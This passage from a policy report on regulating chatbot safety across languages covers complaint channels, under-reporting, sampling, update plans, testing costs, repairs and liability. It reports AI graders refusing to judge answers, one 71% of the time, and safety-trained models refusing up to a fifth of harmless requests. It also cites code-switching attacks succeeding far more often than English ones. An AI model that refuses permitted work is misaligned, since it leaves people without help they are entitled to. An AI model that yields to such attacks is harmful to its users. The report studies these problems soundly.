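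The user should be able to correct the entry, because software that identifies languages can confuse related ones or fail to recognise Hindi written in Latin letters. The user's country or phone settings are poor substitutes, because an Afghan in Hamburg may have a phone set to German but write to the chatbot in Pashto.

The company should also keep the original text. Suppose a Farsi speaker complains that the chatbot told her to contact the Iranian embassy. If staff see only a short English summary, they may not realise that she is a refugee and that the advice was dangerous.

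People also need a way to complain in their own language. Translating the complaint button helps little if the form is in English or nobody at the company can read the complaints. The company should accept voice messages from people who don't write easily, and anonymous complaints from those who fear the authorities. Clinics and aid organisations should be able to report on someone's behalf, since a nurse may recognise bad advice that the patient trusted. A fluent speaker should read the conversation within a few days of any report of death or serious injury.

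### Equal harm, unequal reports

Even with good forms, a regulator can't compare languages by counting complaints. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = users × share of users harmed × share of harms reported

In the invented example below, a chatbot harms one in 1,000 users each year in both English and Pashto. English speakers report 5% of these harms, but Pashto speakers report only 0.5%, because fewer of them recognise the bad advice or know where to complain.

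| | English | Pashto |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000,000 | 200,000 |
| People harmed | 10,000 | 200 |
| Share of harms reported | 5% | 0.5% |
| Reports | 500 | 1 |
| Reports per million users | 50 | 5 |

A regulator that looked only at the number of reports would see 500 in English and one in Pashto, and would probably put all its effort into English. Dividing by the number of users corrects for the size of the two communities, but the chatbot still appears ten times safer in Pashto. If it were five times as dangerous in Pashto as in English, it would harm 1,000 Pashto speakers and produce five reports, or 25 per million users, so it would still look twice as safe in Pashto as in English.

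There might also be no Pashto reports. If one report is expected per year, the chance of receiving none in a given year is about 37%. A regulator could easily take the absence of reports as a sign that the system is causing little harm in Pashto.

Conversely, better complaint channels can make a product seem to have become less safe. If a new Pashto form raised the share of harms reported from 0.5% to 5%, the expected number of reports would rise from one to ten with no change in safety. A regulator that penalised companies for receiving more complaints would discourage them from building such forms. Regulators should investigate individual reports and sudden increases, but use other evidence to compare languages.

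### Reviewing a sample of conversations

One source of such evidence is active monitoring, which doesn't depend on complaints. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* describes such monitoring of DERM, an AI system that assesses skin lesions in Britain's National Health Service. Its maker, Skin Analytics, collects performance data as part of routine surveillance, and the patients have included people of all six Fitzpatrick skin types. The data are not public, so outsiders must ask the company for access.

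A chatbot company could have fluent speakers review a fixed number of randomly chosen conversations in each language. This would be better than sampling in proportion to use, which would leave few conversations to review in less-used languages. If a company had 50 million conversations in English and 200,000 in Pashto, reviewing one in 10,000 would cover 5,000 in English but only 20 in Pashto.

Dangerous advice may be too rare to detect reliably with a simple random sample. If it appears in one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of containing any. The company could instead sample conversations about urgent medical problems. If these make up 2% of all conversations and contain all the dangerous advice, then 5% of them contain dangerous advice, and a sample of 500 would include about 25 cases. However, the software that picks out medical conversations may miss many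 of those in Pashto, so reviewers should also read some conversations it didn't select.

Reviewers would see private material, including illnesses, immigration problems and thoughts of suicide. Software can remove names, addresses and phone numbers before anyone reads a conversation, but in a small language community the story itself may identify the person. The company could let users opt out, choose reviewers who live elsewhere and publish only totals large enough to protect individuals. It should also delete the sample after a fixed period.

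If refugees opt out more often than other users, the sample will miss some of the people most at risk. Automated review would let fewer people read the conversations, but automated graders are often less reliable in the languages that most need checking. Aid organisations could help by recruiting volunteers who agree to share their conversations. Their questions might not be typical, but the volunteers could say whether they followed the advice and what happened, which a reviewer usually can't tell from the text.

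### Updates under a plan agreed in advance

Monitoring results can become outdated quickly, because a developer may change a model or its filters many times a year. Since December 2022, American device law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without filing the new application they would otherwise require, as the Federal Register order explains.

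Under the FDA's guidance, a plan for future changes to an AI device should describe the changes, explain how the company will make and test them, and assess their risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain its scan-reading software on images from new scanners. It would agree with the FDA beforehand on the test images and the accuracy the new version must reach.

A plan for a chatbot could require the developer to repeat its safety tests in every covered language before each update, using some new prompts each time. If the update passed, the developer could release it at once. If it failed only in Swahili, the developer could keep Swahili users on the previous version while fixing the problem. Adding a language, replacing the underlying model or removing a filter would fall outside the plan and need a fuller review. The developer could release an urgent repair immediately but would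 have to run the tests within a few days.

The plan should compare each update with a fixed reference version, not just with the previous one. Suppose 1% of a model's answers in Swahili are unsafe at first, and the plan allows each update to be up to half a percentage point worse than the last. After eight updates, the rate could reach 5% even though every update passed.

Small changes are also hard to detect. By the formula used for tests before release, telling a rate of 1.5% from one of 1% would take about 7,700 prompts per language, while telling 3% from 1% would take only about 760. Comparing each version with a fixed reference can therefore reveal a gradual decline that comparing successive versions would miss.

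Many people use a model through another company's product, such as a clinic's chatbot. The model's developer should tell that company about an update before it takes effect and supply the test results for each language. The clinic could then delay the update or test it on its own patients' questions. The clinic should also pass on reports of harm to the developer, because the developer may never see the conversations.

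The developer of an open-weight model usually can't see how people use downloaded copies, but it can offer a public address for complaints and publish warnings about weaknesses in particular languages. Companies that run these models for the public have access to the conversations and are in contact with users, so the duty to monitor should fall mainly on them.

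## Costs, compliance and the risk of losing service

Testing a chatbot's safety in one more language would probably cost between $3,000 and $17,000, a negligible expense for a large AI company but not for a small one. The cost of fixing unsafe answers is harder to estimate, although researchers have removed most of them from several small models. The main objection to a rule on languages is that companies might stop supporting small languages to avoid these costs, as some medical device makers dropped products under stricter European rules.

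### The price of a test

Suppose a test in one language has 600 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. If two graders each spend three minutes on every answer, as in the earlier estimate, grading takes 80 hours in total. Three minutes is a reasonable assumption because Neuwinger and colleagues allowed about 30 minutes for a person to judge 40 prompts, or 45 seconds each, and a model's answer is usually much longer than a prompt.

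Raters earned $12 an hour for *BabelSafe* and $18 for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test in Southeast Asian languages. Professionals who adapted prompts in the 28-language project cited by Mustafa and Wu earned up to $54 an hour. The cost per prompt varies even more. For *TukaBench*, native speakers corrected machine translations into seven African languages at $0.50 a prompt. A professional earning $54 an hour who spent ten minutes on each prompt would cost $9 a prompt.

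The low estimate below uses $18 an hour and $0.50 a prompt, and the high one $54 and $9. Both add half again for recruiting and training graders and settling disagreements:

cost = 1.5 × (prompts × price per prompt + grading hours × hourly pay)

| Languages | First test | Repeat for a new version, with the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,800–$17,000 | $2,200–$6,500 |
| 10 | $28,000–$170,000 | $22,000–$65,000 |
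| 24 | $66,000–$410,000 | $52,000–$160,000 |
| 100 | $280,000–$1.7 million | $220,000–$650,000 |

Testing 12 versions a year in 100 languages would cost a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue less than 0.1% of that revenue, even at the high estimate. A single test in ten languages would cost a company with $1 million in revenue 3% to 17% of it. For an open-weight project with a $100,000 grant, the cheap test in 24 languages would use two thirds of the grant.

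These figures exclude tests for weapons and cyberattacks, which need scarcer experts. Graders may also be hard to find quickly, even with funding. Neuwinger and colleagues prepared online forms in 60 languages for people with experience in AI safety or content moderation, and so far have 15 sets of ratings in 11 languages. They did not pay graders, so a regulator with a budget would probably do better.

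Automated grading is cheaper, but people still need to check enough of it. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had 18 people check 3,000 of the 60,000 answers in their South Asian test. That left only about 25 checked answers for each combination of model and language, too few to show whether the grader was too lenient with a particular model in Odia.

Some automated graders also refuse to judge answers. Azime and colleagues asked three models to judge answers to unsafe prompts in African languages. Claude Fable 5 failed to return a judgment 71% of the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash 36% and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.1%. Gemini failed only 5% of the time when the prompts were in English, so an evaluator who tested it only in English would have discovered the higher failure rate only after starting to grade in African languages. Human reviewers agreed with 87% to 96% of GPT-5.6 Sol's labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba.

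### The price of a repair

To repair a weakness found in testing, a developer needs training data, computing power and another round of tests. Neuwinger and colleagues trained four small open-weight models on machine-written examples in 44 languages. They first trained each model on refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, then on pairs of its own answers, one better than the other. The table compares the models before and after both stages, using separate test prompts in 60 languages.

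| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Maths score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |

All four models became safer but worse at maths, and Olmo began to refuse one harmless request in five, although some of the requests classed as harmless were debatable. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general training material they mixed in partly caused the drop in maths, so a developer with better material might see a smaller drop. Still, a company would hesitate to release a version of Llama that had lost 15 points in maths, and that loss may matter more to the company than the expense of the training.

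Performance improved almost as much in the 16 languages left out of the training as in the 44 included, so a developer may not need to pay for training data in every language. Neuwinger and colleagues have also published their data for anyone to use.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a similar spread. Its method uses a model's own behaviour in well-supported languages to teach it safer behaviour in others. Training covered four of the ten test languages, but safety also improved in languages it left out, particularly those with little text. In one setting, however, 64% of answers still counted as failures. Nearly all of these were invalid rather than unsafe, a problem that safety training cannot fix when the model is unable to write the language.

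Other methods change only part of the model. The one in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* adjusts about 3% of the parameters, and it improved safety in ten languages without reducing general ability. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) locates the parts of a model that produce refusals in well-supported languages and are also active in others, then trains only those. On the two models tested, attacks succeeded less often on average than with the competing methods. *MPO* trains a model to prefer safe answers as strongly in other languages as in its best one, and it also improved safety in three open-weight models without making them less useful.

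Code-switching is harder to fix. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* cites research in which attacks succeeded about 9% of the time in English and 69% in mixed languages. A light correction recovered about 80% of the lost safety, so roughly one attack in five would still succeed. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) warns that translating every message into English first, which may seem simpler, can change or lose the harmful intent.

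Small groups can make some of these repairs themselves. Azime and colleagues used a single high-end chip to train a small Qwen model already adapted to African languages. The training raised its average safety score across ten African languages from 50.5 to 73.9 out of 100, but lowered its cultural understanding score from 58.2 to 47.8. Training on the same examples with explicit safety labels added reduced the safety score to 38.5, below the original 50.5, so an attempted repair can make a model less safe.

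GPT-5.6 Luna, which had no such extra training, scored 96.7 in the African languages and 98.8 in English, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. The grader came from the same company as GPT-5.6 Luna and may have favoured it, but the result suggests that a large developer can nearly close the gap between the African languages and English. A clinic that needs a chatbot in Wolof might be safer buying access to a leading model than improving a small one, if it can afford the fees and can send patients' questions to another company.

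No public figure seems to exist for what a frontier developer spends on closing a safety gap between languages. For small models, the data can be free and the computing modest. Most of the remaining cost is for people who can check that the fix worked.

### Would companies drop small languages?

A company can avoid the cost of tests and repairs in a language by ending service in that language. A company that released a new version every month would spend about $27,000 to $89,000 a year on testing one language. That is one to four cents per user if the language has two million users, but 50 cents to $1.80 if it has 50,000, which may be more than the company earns from each user.

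Something similar may have happened in medicine after the EU tightened its rules on devices and diagnostic tests in 2017. According to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025), in 2024 only 52% of manufacturers intended to bring their orphan devices, which serve small numbers of patients, under the new rules, and 29% planned to bring none. These figures come from a survey by the trade group MedTech Europe (2025), which also complains of the high cost of certification.

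In a study for the Commission, the consultancy EY found cuts across the wider market. RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* (2026) reports that 57% of survey respondents had reduced their range of devices and 24% had stopped making devices for the EU market, although it gives the second figure as 17% elsewhere. Among large companies, 69% had cut their range, compared with 13% of small and medium-sized ones. Large companies have more products to cut, so this difference does not show that the rules were easier for smaller ones.

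Manufacturers have an interest in blaming regulation. The reasons they gave the European Commission for withdrawing products included low sales, low profits and products nearing the end of their lives. Some of these products would have left the market anyway, and the Commission concluded that nobody can yet credibly estimate how much the rules alone reduced supply. But almost 60% of healthcare professionals reported shortages in the previous three years, and according to the evaluation, shortages particularly affect children and patients with rare diseases. The evidence is good enough to take the risk seriously, but not to predict how many languages would lose service under a similar rule.

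Technology companies have withdrawn services too, though usually from countries rather than languages. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the data protection authority objected to its use of personal data, and restored it about a month later with changes. In 2024, Meta did not release its new image-capable models in the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation. Companies also leave out languages when no safety rule applies, as Microsoft does with Hindi in Copilot.

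Two differences make withdrawal less likely for chatbots than for medical devices. Certifying a device and its maker's quality system usually takes 13 to 24 months, whereas a language test could take a few weeks. To withdraw, a device maker only has to stop production, but a chatbot company has to block a language its model can already write, which users will notice.

The risk of losing service also depends on what the rule requires. A company that only has to publish results can write "not tested" beside Pashto, so it has little reason to leave. A minimum standard gives it a much stronger reason, because it must pay to improve the chatbot and may still fail. If the company stopped serving Pashto speakers, they would avoid the chatbot's bad medical advice but also lose its help with letters, forms and homework.

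### Keeping small languages in service

Phased deadlines give companies time to prepare. A rule could first require companies to publish safety results for widely used languages, then add smaller languages and minimum standards. But the EU's experience with medical devices shows that extra time is not enough. After extending its deadlines several times, the European Commission (2025) called the extensions "only a short-term solution" that left the structural problems in place. By late 2024, 14 of 50 certification bodies still reported that fewer than a quarter of their clients had finished certifying the devices they meant to keep. Governments would need to use the extra time to build tests and train graders.

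Shared test sets would reduce the cost for everyone. Preparing prompts accounts for about a fifth of the low estimate above for a first test and about three fifths of the high estimate. Neuwinger and colleagues offer more than 200,000 free test prompts in 60 languages. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes another shared set, with 6,448 prompts from six Asian countries. Teams in each country chose which dangers to cover and combined questions with pictures. One prompt is about packing an e-cigarette. Advice on how to do this is harmless in most places but could get a traveller to Singapore into trouble.

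However, free prompts don't lower the cost of repeat tests, because the answers still need grading. A regulator would also need some secret prompts, because developers can train on public ones.

Exemptions are the most direct way to prevent withdrawal, but they remove protection from the people the rule is meant to help. Exempting only small companies would also leave much of the problem unsolved, since most of the large companies in EY's survey had cut their range. A better approach would be to reduce the duty for languages with few users, as in the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, while keeping full tests for services that give medical or legal advice. A small company selling a health chatbot in Pashto would then have to test it in Pashto, but not in 23 other languages.

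The EU also lets authorities approve a device without the usual assessment when patients need it. They have done so 750 times for medical devices and 49 times for diagnostic tests, though some devices are counted more than once because several countries approved them. Similarly, if no safer chatbot was available, a regulator could let a company whose chatbot failed the standard in Tigrinya keep offering it in that language for a year, with a warning and a plan to fix it.

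Companies should also have to announce a withdrawal in advance. Since January 2025, device makers in the EU have had to give notice before an interruption in supply that could harm patients. Authorities have received about 40 notices, roughly a third of them for devices with no alternative. With similar notice, an aid organisation could look for another chatbot before its users lost the first one.

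### Who answers for a modified model

A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model should be responsible for the finished product in every language it offers, because it chooses the users and the purpose. The model's developer should be responsible for the model itself. If the product fails in Pashto, testing it with and without the filter the company added can show whether the company or the developer has to fix it.

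This division would also save small companies money, because they could rely on the developer's results for general safety and test only what they had added. Testing 100 prompts about a company's own service would cost about $350 to $2,200 per language under the same assumptions. A test of this size would find only severe failures, but it could reveal that the company's instructions had led the model to answer in English.

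Under the EU's 2017 device regulation, a distributor that changes a device's intended purpose, or alters it in a way that could affect compliance, takes on the manufacturer's duties. Translating the instructions does not count as such a change. The principle is useful for modified AI models, where adding a language to a chatbot should count, as it does under Meta's terms for Llama 4, because the language affects how the chatbot behaves.

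The original developer should remain responsible for the version it released, and anyone who modifies it and offers the new version should test that version. Azime and colleagues moved a model's safety score by more than 20 points using one chip, so a rule that applied only to modifications using a lot of computing power would miss important changes.

Someone experimenting at home should have no duty to test. A volunteer who publishes a model for Igala speakers could start with a label saying that nobody has tested its safety. A company that offers this model to the public would have to test it. Regulators can enforce these rules against companies and large hosting sites, but not against an anonymous person who shares a file.

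### Who can check the results

No single organisation has the skills to check a long list of languages. The table lists groups that have recently found speakers for safety work.

| Work | Languages | People |
|---|---|---|
| Vij and colleagues | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu | Government institutes, each grading one to three languages |
| Azime and colleagues | Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba, isiZulu | Three native speakers and a coordinator for each language |
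| Parrish and colleagues | Bengali, English, Hindi, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Tamil, Urdu | Paid raters in India and Singapore, volunteer researchers elsewhere |
| *SEA-SafeguardBench* | Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese | Fifty students, from 3 for Filipino to 15 for Thai |

Together they cover 28 languages, but not Pashto or Tigrinya. For Pashto, the best evidence in this field comes from native speakers who worked with Respond Crisis Translation. Speakers' organisations like this one may also recognise dangers that a government translator would miss, such as advice to contact an embassy.

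AI safety institutes can run tests and share methods across countries. In the first of the joint tests described earlier, Singapore ran the models and wrote the grading guide, so the other institutes could contribute speakers without building their own systems. In the later test of agents, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), France and South Korea also ran their own variations. This arrangement could also work for a regulator if a central office ran the models and speakers' organisations graded the answers.

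The regulator would not need to repeat every test. If it chose three of 24 languages at random, grading would take 240 hours. If a developer had published false results in six languages, the regulator would have a 60% chance of picking at least one of them. With only one false result, the chance would fall to 12.5%. For that reason, the regulator should also choose languages based on complaints and surprisingly good scores.

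Approving private evaluators takes time. In the EU, certification bodies for medical devices waited an average of 1,041 days for approval under the new rules. By October 2025, 51 had been approved, but only 19 for diagnostic tests. National authorities supervise them separately, and manufacturers complain that the bodies interpret the same requirements differently. A rule on languages should therefore have one grading guide and enough approved evaluators before its deadlines take effect.

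Evaluators should also be independent of the companies they check. Employees of Google, Microsoft and Amazon helped write *Pluralis*, and Google's charitable arm helped fund *AfriGuard*. These ties don't make either test unreliable, but a developer should not choose and pay the people who decide whether it passes. Large developers could instead pay into a common fund that the regulator would use to hire graders and train more in languages such as Tigrinya.
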